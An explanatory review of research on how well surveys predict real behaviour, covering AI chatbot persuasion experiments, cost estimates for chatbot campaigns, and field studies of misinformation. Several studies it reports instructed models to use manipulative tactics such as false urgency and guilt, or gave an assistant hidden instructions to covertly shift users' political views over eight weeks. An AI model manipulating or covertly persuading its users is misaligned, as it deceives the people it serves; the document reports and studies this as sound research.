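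The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced. Their effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, a twelvefold difference. For all eight strategies, the researchers told the model to get the participant to sign. Any surrogate would have difficulty predicting the differences between eight versions of a fairly effective treatment. A wider comparison that included leaflets, weak models and no message might well show a positive correlation, since persuasive conversations raised both support and signing above those of the control group.

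Even so, the results show why relying on attitude surveys is risky in practice. A safety team that saw an effect of 0.02 standard deviations might conclude that a strategy was harmless, but every strategy in these experiments raised signing by at least 16 points. The survey would not have detected the model's ability to mobilize people who already agreed, which is the ability that matters to a group trying to turn sympathisers into activists.

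However, signing a petition is free, takes only a minute and commits the signer to very little. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues say that their results may not extend to higher-stakes behaviour, such as vaccination. Their participants were also paid to talk with the chatbot, and it is uncertain how many people would do so unpaid.

The comparison with human experts offers some support for using attitude surveys to predict action. In the last experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 fundraisers from a company that had collected over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. Earlier, AI had also changed political attitudes more than fundraisers from the same company did, so the attitude results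 correctly predicted which would raise more money. But the AI's lead was larger in donations, where its effect was more than three times the fundraisers', than in attitudes, where it was less than twice theirs.

This is a single comparison between two very different kinds of persuader. The researchers chose the model because it had done best at changing attitudes, but took its strategy from work on political action, so the experiment does not show that the prompt with the highest attitude score would also raise the most money. The effect may not last, since the researchers detected no effect of either kind of persuader when participants could donate again about four and a half months later.

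These experiments suggest that attitude surveys can detect large differences, such as whether people had a conversation or not, but are unreliable for ranking prompts that are all fairly effective. The conclusion can also depend on which outcome researchers choose. Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and human persuaders were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing what people said they intended to do.

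### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Counting a model's manipulative tactics is easier than measuring their effects on people. If the count predicted the effects, developers could use it as an early warning before release. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested for this link at Google DeepMind with Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and covered public policy, finance and health.

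Participants gave an initial view, for example on how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either talked with the model or read cards that argued for one side. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. The researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics with some participants, and told it not to deceive or invent information with others. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. They could sign a petition, donate part of their bonus, invest it, or give some of it up for a trial of a food supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were made up.

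In the policy studies, another AI model searched the conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Both versions were more effective than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign a petition, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the instructions to manipulate led more people to strengthen their existing beliefs, but did not lead significantly more of them to invest. In health, the instructions changed more people's minds.

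The relationship also varied by tactic. People were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These correlations don't show which tactics work. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, and the resistance would then explain both the tactic and the failure. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is better evidence because it was randomized. In the policy studies, more than tripling the rate of manipulative responses produced no detectable gain, though the studies could have missed a small one. The researchers did not count tactics in the finance and health conversations, so those results show only the effect of the instructions.

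Counting manipulative tactics may still be worthwhile, because Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as wrong in itself, even if it fails. But the count was a poor proxy for changed beliefs or behaviour.

These studies are less informative about whether beliefs predict action. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, so those the model failed to persuade could not sign the one it favoured, which builds a link between belief and behaviour into the results. Even so, in the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely than the others to become more confident in their initial view, but more likely to commit to an action or spend money. The country figures combine people who talked with the model and people who read the cards, so Indian participants may just have been readier to say yes. But a survey of beliefs alone would not have shown their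 greater willingness to act.

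## From paid attention to real audiences

The researchers in all of these persuasion experiments paid people to take part, and attending to the message was part of the job. A campaign or a propagandist has to win that attention first. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and must then accept it. Across a population:

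*average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it*

In forced-exposure experiments, researchers pay or require participants to attend to a message. Nearly all participants therefore receive it, and the experiment measures only how much it changes the opinions of people who do. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 1% of voters ever have one, average opinion moves by 0.1 points.

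Even that multiplication can mislead, because people who follow politics closely receive more political messages and are harder to persuade. Suppose 20% of the engaged half of the electorate would talk with a political chatbot and shift by 2 points, while 2% of the other half would talk with it and shift by 10. If a survey had everyone talk with the chatbot, the average effect would be 6 points. Multiplying that by the 11% who would talk with it voluntarily predicts a shift of 0.66 points across the electorate, but the actual shift would be 0.3 points.

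### The price of a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both steps. Their first experiment had 5,198 participants from Prolific, a website where people do surveys for money. Some talked with a chatbot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The chatbot and the teacher both argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees. A control group watched an unrelated video.

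The chatbot and the teacher were equally persuasive. Each immediately raised the share of people supporting the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or an AI. In the second experiment, 5,267 people either chatted with a newer model or watched a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, on one of three issues. The chatbot was again no more persuasive, and the advertisements did slightly better on the full rating scale.

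The researchers then looked for people willing to talk with a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, which led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for computing. If 5% of those people changed their minds for good, as the five-week result suggests, each persuaded voter cost $74. The team also tried offering people $1 for a conversation, and calculated the cost of hiring people on Prolific.

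| Way of reaching people | Cost per person reached | Share of survey effect assumed to remain | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta offer | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 Meta offer | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |

The journal version, published in 2026, has almost the same figures. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives 5,150 participants for the first experiment and a cost of $48 to $75 for the chatbot, compared with what is still $100 for traditional methods.

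A "persuaded voter" in these calculations is someone who came to support a policy, but that support amounts to a vote only if the policy is on the ballot.

The cheap routes can also persuade only a limited number of people. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, so hiring every one of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Chen and colleagues think this may be an upper limit, because a university placed the advertisements and people respond more readily to universities.

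The conversations were also shorter than those in the survey, where participants typically wrote four messages. Of the 102 people who took up the $1 offer, 29 stopped after one message. Counting only the other 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

People sound more willing to take part when they are only asked whether they would. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK a description of outreach by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to take part was 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, with no detectable difference between a human campaigner and an AI. Averages near the middle of the scale are hard to reconcile with a take-up below 1% for a dollar. The settings differed, but stated willingness looks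 like another proxy that needs checking against behaviour.

Participants rated AI outreach as less acceptable by almost 0.6 points, thought worse of the organisation behind it by about half a point, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. An AI conversation may therefore make people less willing to have later ones. In the UK, however, the more people usually avoided talking about politics, the more willing they were to take part with an AI relative to a human, so chatbots might reach a few voters whom canvassers can't.

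### How much rests on the deflator

The $100 and $74 figures, which appear to give the chatbot a modest advantage, rest on very different assumptions about how much of the survey effect would remain in the field.

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what percentage of a video's effect in the survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, arguing that campaign effects in the field are often minimal and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed that 100% of the survey effect would remain. They also used the practitioners' price of $50 per thousand video views, although Google's own figures were between $2.70 and $8.10. All three choices make the chatbot look better relative to video. Chen and colleagues acknowledge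 the mismatch and call the calculation a bounding exercise.

The cost follows from a simple formula:

*cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ (0.05 × deflator)*

Here is the calculation redone with the same deflator for both methods. Only the $100 and $74 figures are published; the others are recalculations.

| Share of survey effect that remains | Video advertisement | Chatbot, unpaid Meta offer |
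|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 60% | $2 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $74 |

Applying the experts' median deflator to both gives a cost per persuaded voter of about $7 for advertising and about $526 for the chatbot. The chatbot is about 74 times as expensive under any shared deflator, because reaching one person with it costs about 74 times as much. Even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, the advertisement is cheaper as long as it keeps more than about 1.4% of its own.

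The $526 is not a forecast either. The experts were thinking about video, and a conversation may keep more of its effect in the field, since someone who clicks on an offer and starts typing is at least paying attention. On the other hand, the transcripts showed that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those from Meta. The comparison depends on the chatbot's deflator, which nobody in this study measured.

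Better models would still leave a large gap in cost. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as an advertisement when the topic was immigration and about 2.3 times as persuasive when it was the minimum wage. For the minimum wage, the advertisement's figure came from the earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the samples. Advantages of that size would shrink a 74-fold gap to about 32-fold to 49-fold.

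A cheaper way of starting conversations would matter far more, and text messaging is an obvious candidate. Political campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to hold conversations with voters, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their comparison of AI with expert persuaders.

### What campaign contact does in the field

Experiments on real campaigns are the best reason for a very small deflator. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the cost study, and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. They found persuasion in two unusual situations. The first was when campaigns contacted voters long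 before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, though that effect faded. The second was when organisers campaigned against a candidate with unusually unpopular positions and had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters.

An average effect of zero can't be used to scale down the survey estimate, because the cost per persuaded voter would then be infinite. The zero also comes from general elections, where most voters have a party, know a good deal about the main candidates and hear from both sides, whereas the cost study measured opinions on a policy. Even with forced exposure in a survey, opposing chatbots moved Americans much less on Harris and Trump than chatbots typically move people on policies. So part of the gap between a 13-point survey effect and a null result at the polls comes from a difference in what the researchers asked about.

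Reception also does not explain every failure to persuade. A voter who talks with a canvasser has received the message, so when canvassing fails to persuade, at least some of the failure must come from voters not accepting the message.

Some field evidence points the other way. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite work on deep canvassing, which has durably shifted entrenched attitudes. Canvassers exchange personal stories with people at the door and refrain from judging them. Because these are conversations about issues, they resemble a persuasive chatbot more closely than a candidate's advertisement does, although they reach only people who open the door.

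### People who bring politics to a chatbot

People now take political questions to chatbots unprompted, which weakens the assumption behind all of this that a persuader has to buy or win the audience's attention. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two in a mayoral primary asked Claude about strategic voting. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman.

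Cases like these show that it happens, but not how often. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 US conversations with Claude in one week of September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In roughly 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for. At the September rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections or voting about every 20 weeks.

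Political use of Claude rose sharply around the 2026 midterms. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's usage data, found a smaller increase of about 20% in the share of political conversations in states that held primaries in May. It also found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

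Claude's users may not be typical, and people who ask ChatGPT about their ballots could behave differently. Surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in March and April 2026 found that 3% to 4.4% of US adults had used Claude in the past week. The share of conversations that are political is also a poor measure of the share of voters who are influenced by chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes all year and about a ballot measure once has very few political conversations, but may still have let the chatbot decide their vote.

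The timing and subject of these conversations strengthen the counterargument. Persuasion fades, but people ask most just before they vote, so it has little time to fade. Anthropic also found that users were much more likely to want help weighing options or deciding when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often have little other information about these contests, so the null result for general elections may not apply to them.

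But this free exposure does little for an outside campaign, which would still have to pay to attract an audience to its own chatbot. It benefits whoever controls a popular chatbot or can influence the sources it draws on. That threat needs a different test from the one for a propagandist with an advertising budget.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran such a test in the run-up to the midterms. They built a general-purpose assistant on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

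- For the stealth group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group used the assistant without those instructions.
- The third group also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a standard survey experiment.

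The eight-week stealth campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The conversation shifted support for a proposed payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the stealth campaign shifted it by 1 point, which was not distinguishable from zero.

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had picked a subject that comes up in talk about work and money and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then gave users in every group an economics news story and suggested economic topics, and the stealth group's figure reached 60% by the end. Overall, the assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

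Acceptance was a bigger problem than reception. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the campaign reached. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the overall effect, but it would still have been about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users whose earlier chats had offered more openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

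The stealth effect was probably smaller partly because basic income came up only in passing. The sentences about it came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, against 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. Another likely reason is that the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but the stealth effect up to eight weeks after a mention. In a side experiment in the same project, participants paid to discuss social media with a biased assistant kept about 60% of the initial shift three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded to 36% of its initial size, the lower of the one-month figures for GPT-4o in the *Science* study, it would be about 0.13, still nearly four times the stealth effect.

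The ratio of 0.034 to 0.36 is about 9%, between the 1% that Chen and colleagues assumed for video and the experts' 14%. But the two groups got different messages, so the ratio compares a covert strategy with an open one. It can't serve as the missing deflator for chatbots because it doesn't measure how much of the same conversation's effect would remain outside a survey.

A company could instruct its chatbot to push harder, but users might notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it measurably less during the trial, but they were paid to use it, so the trial can't show how many would have stopped using it without pay.

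Velez and colleagues list limitations that could make their results overstate or understate persuasion in ordinary use. The payments and suggested topics probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would, and opinions on basic income are probably easier to move than opinions on more polarised issues. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The final survey closed about a month before the election and recorded no votes, and only about 0.7% of the conversations concerned the midterms. The results therefore provide little evidence about someone who has no strong view and asks a chatbot on Election Day which judge to vote for.

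## What field studies of misinformation show about behaviour

The trial by Velez and colleagues followed people for eight weeks but recorded opinions, not votes. Research on misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not it is meant to deceive) has come closer to recording what people do. Some studies link the posts in a person's feed to that person's vote, and others examine differences in deaths or violence between places. People produced nearly all of the content in these studies, but AI-made falsehoods have to reach an audience through the same feeds and broadcasters. The results are therefore relevant to the steps towards real harm that persuasion surveys don't measure.

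### Who sees false content

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that impersonated Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimate that about 32 million US users had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds. They surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and the polling firm YouGov later asked the respondents how they had voted. They also collected 1.2 billion posts, covering eight months, from the accounts the respondents followed, and identified those from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns.

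One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, feeds contained an average of about 4 Russian posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from US politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

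Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed research on other false or extreme content and found similar concentration.

| Content | Who saw most of it | Their share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Russian accounts on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 70% |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 80% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
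| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016 to 2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |
| 490 untrustworthy websites, 2016 | The 20% of Americans with the most conservative news diets | 62% |

Misinformation can reach many people even if most of them see little of it. Facebook reported that Russian posts had reached as many as 126 million Americans, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Estimates of misinformation's share also depend on which media are counted. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, while fake news websites made up 0.1% of the national media diet in another study, which also counted television.

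This concentration creates a problem for laboratory experiments. If 1% of users receive 70% of the posts, each of them receives on average about 230 times as many as any other user. An experiment that shows everyone one false post therefore tests a level of exposure that few people have, because the typical user sees almost none and heavy users see many.

### What the Twitter study could detect

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions on eight issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. They were also no more likely to switch their vote to Trump.

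The Twitter study could rule out large effects but not small ones. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, it excluded a relationship bigger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is about six times the effect of the covert chatbot campaign, so the study would have missed an effect as small as the campaign's. On voting, the best estimate was that Russian posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so if the posts influenced nobody else, a gain of 0.78 points among Twitter users would come to roughly 0.16 points across the electorate. Trump won Wisconsin, one of his closest states, by 0.77 points.

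The study is much less informative about heavy exposure, because 1% of the sample is only about 15 people. It also counted a post as an exposure if it appeared in someone's timeline, whether or not they read it. The average respondent followed accounts that together produced more than 3,000 posts a day, so most people must have missed most of those posts.

Exposure was not random. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as age or long-held party loyalty, but not of changes during the campaign that had other causes. Someone who already preferred Trump also could not switch to him. The null result on votes therefore partly reflects who saw the posts, and it does not show how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. Eady and colleagues say that a different distribution of exposure could have produced a different relationship.

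The study did not cover the hacking of political opponents or Russian activity on other platforms. It suggests that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which could have weakened trust in elections even if the posts changed few votes.

### Shares and likes as measures of exposure

Platforms rarely publish how many people saw a post, but outsiders can often count its shares and likes. These counts can be misleading because people do most of their reading in private and choose what to share partly based on how they want to appear. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in the US in which fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Judging people's reading by the most-shared links would make fake news look nearly three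 times as common as it was.

Many survey experiments measure behaviour even less directly, since they only ask people whether they would share a headline. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, checked these answers against real sharing. They had asked 993 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about political headlines, and they counted the tweets and retweets for 68 of those headlines. The correlation was 0.47 (the paper's abstract gives 0.44). Headlines had on average ten times as many real shares when the proportion of participants willing to share them was 17 percentage points higher.

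A correlation of 0.47 means that the survey accounted for about 22% of the variation in sharing, measured on a logarithmic scale. That is useful for a question that takes almost no effort to ask. As on Twitter, survey participants were less willing to share false headlines than true ones, but the difference was larger in the survey. About half the participants had read that a fact-checking website had checked 75% of the headlines, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users.

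The result is about headlines, so it doesn't show whether the people who said they would share a story went on to share it. Mosleh and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show whether a warning label that reduces stated sharing would reduce real sharing. Medical researchers face the same problem when a marker predicts which patients will do well but not which treatments will help them.

### Vaccination intentions in surveys

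The decision to get vaccinated against COVID-19 has clear consequences for health. Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, ran a randomized trial in the UK and the US. Seeing five social media posts of vaccine misinformation slightly reduced the number of people who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the trial could not replicate a real platform.

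Less exposure to misinformation has had weaker or less consistent effects. For *Quantifying the effects of fake news on behavior* (2021), Greene and Murphy recruited 3,746 people through an Irish news website in May 2020. Each participant read four true stories and two invented ones about COVID-19 once, including a claim that eating chilli peppers might reduce symptoms (Greene, Nieman Lab, 2021). The false stories had small effects on some intentions and none on others. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three later experiments in which a single true or false item about vaccination did not significantly change people's willingness to get vaccinated.

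Beliefs can also change without any detectable change in intentions. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) tested 10,600 people. Misinformation made their beliefs about vaccines less accurate by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, and corrections made them more accurate by 0.16 points. Neither had a detectable effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated. A health ministry that surveyed only beliefs might have expected a fall in vaccination that the data on intentions did not support.

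All of these studies measured only intentions. The consensus statement also describes county-level research in the US, where more vaccine misinformation on Twitter predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy two to six days later. This is closer to real life, but the study measured shares rather than views, and local events could have driven both the tweets and the hesitancy. The statement concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. How much that matters depends on how many people see the content.

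### Persuasion multiplied by views

Allen, Watts and Rand combined the two quantities in a paper published in *Science* in 2024. As MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains, they worked in three stages:

1. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health.
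2. They used ratings by other participants and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that had circulated widely on Facebook between January and March 2021.
3. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who had seen it.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions the most per view. Content with false claims lowered them by 1.5 percentage points, according to the University of Minnesota's news service CIDRAP (2024). But flagged links received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. That is about 0.04 views for each of the 233 million US users, which at 1.5 points per view implies a loss of roughly 0.06 points per user. The researchers estimated 0.05.

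The estimated loss from unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine was 2.28 points per user, 46 times the loss from flagged stories. One unflagged story, a *Chicago Tribune* article headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The doctor had died, and the article said the cause was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never click on it.

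The ratio of 46 is more reliable than the size of either effect. Both effects come from surveys that asked people to look at headlines, which someone scrolling through Facebook may barely notice. If only a tenth of each effect remained in a real feed, the losses would be 0.228 and 0.005 points, but the ratio would be the same. An exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated without the sceptical content would, however, shrink along with the effects.

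The calculation also adds together the effects of separate views. Seeing ten similar headlines may do less than ten times the damage of one, or more if repetition makes the message more convincing. The low reach of flagged links also does not show that fact-checking was unnecessary, since more people might have seen them without it.

These results cast doubt on tests that measure misuse by how often a model writes falsehoods or how well people spot fakes, because most of the estimated harm came from content that fact-checkers had not flagged as false. A detection test would have correctly classed the *Tribune* article as genuine.

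### Cable news at the start of the pandemic

Researchers cannot deliberately mislead people about a deadly disease for weeks, so they look for natural experiments, in which events outside their control expose some people to a message and not others. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) studies one on Fox News. Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson hosted the two most popular cable news programmes in the US, which aired back to back and had about four million daily viewers each. The programmes were similar in 2019, but Carlson began warning about COVID-19 in late January 2020, while Hannity largely ignored or played down the threat until their coverage converged in March.

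An April 2020 survey covered 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or older who watched Fox News. Sean Hannity's viewers reported taking precautions against the coronavirus, such as washing their hands more often or cancelling travel, four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes. Tucker Carlson's viewers reported doing so three to four days earlier than those other viewers. These answers depend on memory, and people who didn't want to worry about the virus may have preferred Hannity.

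The researchers therefore used death records to compare counties where Hannity had a larger audience relative to Carlson with similar counties where it was smaller. In a simple comparison with many controls, an increase of one standard deviation in Hannity's relative audience was associated with 4% more deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April.

Counties that prefer Hannity could still differ in ways that affect the spread of disease. To address this, Bursztyn and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that changes exposure but should not otherwise affect the outcome. They combined how many households outside Fox's audience had a television on when Hannity aired with how popular Fox was at other hours. Where both were high, more people watched Hannity, whether or not they particularly liked him. With this method, the same increase in his relative audience was associated with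 26% more deaths by 28 March and 33% more by 11 April, though the second figure was only marginally significant.

The two methods' estimates of deaths by 28 March differ more than sixfold, so the evidence that Hannity's coverage did harm is stronger than the evidence about how much harm it did. The instrumental estimate is also invalid if the combination of viewing habits affected the spread of the virus in another way. The timing still supports a real effect. The gap in cases between counties stopped growing and began to shrink around the middle or end of March, after the two hosts' coverage had converged, and the gap in deaths did the same about two weeks later.

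Part of the explanation may be that viewers treated the programmes as sources of fact. In a separate experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues offered people a prize for correctly answering a factual question and let them choose a television clip to help. An opinion programme was chosen over a straight news programme by 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of viewers of its liberal rival MSNBC. Raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference.

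An earlier draft of the paper was titled "Misinformation During a Pandemic". The later title fits the evidence better because the two programmes differed in emphasis and interpretation as well as in factual claims.

### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees

In a second natural experiment, *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, from property damage to arson and assault, in 4,466 German municipalities between January 2015 and February 2017. They counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) and estimated how many people in each municipality were active on the page. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in municipalities with more users of the AfD page.

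To test whether the link between posts and attacks arose only because hostile places become more violent when refugees are in the news, Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks in which Facebook or the local internet had failed. The link disappeared during those outages. They also found the same pattern when they replaced AfD users with users of the Facebook page for Nutella, a chocolate spread popular in every region and social class. The link was weaker when other events, such as the European football championship, dominated the news.

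The internet outages provide less evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. The paper's summary statistics imply roughly 300 cases of a municipality losing its internet connection for a week. At the average rate of attacks, these would include only about two attacks in total. The nationwide Facebook outages affected far more places but occurred in only about nine of the 111 weeks.

The study also measured hostile posts, which need not be false. According to the version published in 2021, right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports. Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spread existing hatred of refugees and may have pushed some potential attackers into acting. They do not argue that Facebook created that hatred.

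A study of average opinion could easily miss an effect like this. Suppose 1% of a population of 10 million read a lot of hostile content, which doubles their yearly chance of attacking someone from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That adds ten attacks a year. A sample as large as the Twitter study's would contain about 15 of these heavy readers, and the chance of even one extra attack among them would be one in several hundred.

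### Experiments on the platforms

Around the 2020 US election, researchers changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment described by Budak and colleagues, they recruited a large sample of consenting users and randomly assigned some of them to a chronological feed instead of one ranked by the platform's algorithm. After three months, the change had no measurable effect on a range of political attitudes. In another experiment, showing people less content from politically like-minded sources did not reduce their hostility towards the other party.

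The first experiment, often taken as a test of algorithms, also provides some evidence about the effects of exposure. People who switched from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their attitudes did not measurably change. They also saw less content from like-minded sources, and the two changes could have offset each other.

These experiments randomly assigned exposure, which was not possible in the Twitter study. But their averages would hide an effect on a small group of heavy users, and political attitudes are only a proxy for behaviour. The experiments also changed only individual participants' feeds. If a platform makes politicians or newspapers more sensational, that affects both groups in the experiment, so comparing them will not reveal it.

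Other experiments have paid people to leave Facebook or otherwise reduced their use of it. In the US, this did not affect hostility between parties, though it brought people's positions on issues closer together. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stopped using Facebook came to view members of other groups less favourably. Budak and colleagues do not explain this result, but it is a reason not to assume that an effect found in the US will have the same direction elsewhere.

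### The dispute over the size of the threat

Budak and colleagues conclude that public debate overstates the problem. In their view, most people see little false or extreme content, those who see a lot usually seek it out, and causal studies have mostly not found the broad social harms that commentators attribute to social media. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argue instead that people understate the threat from misinformation.

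The evidence on exposure is compatible with both positions, because low average exposure does not imply low harm. Budak and colleagues say that the risk is highest among the people who consume the most. They want platforms to report exposure for this group, and they describe the research linking social media to hate crimes as worrying. Their review therefore gives a reader who cares mainly about election results more reason to be reassured than it gives someone responsible for protecting refugee shelters.

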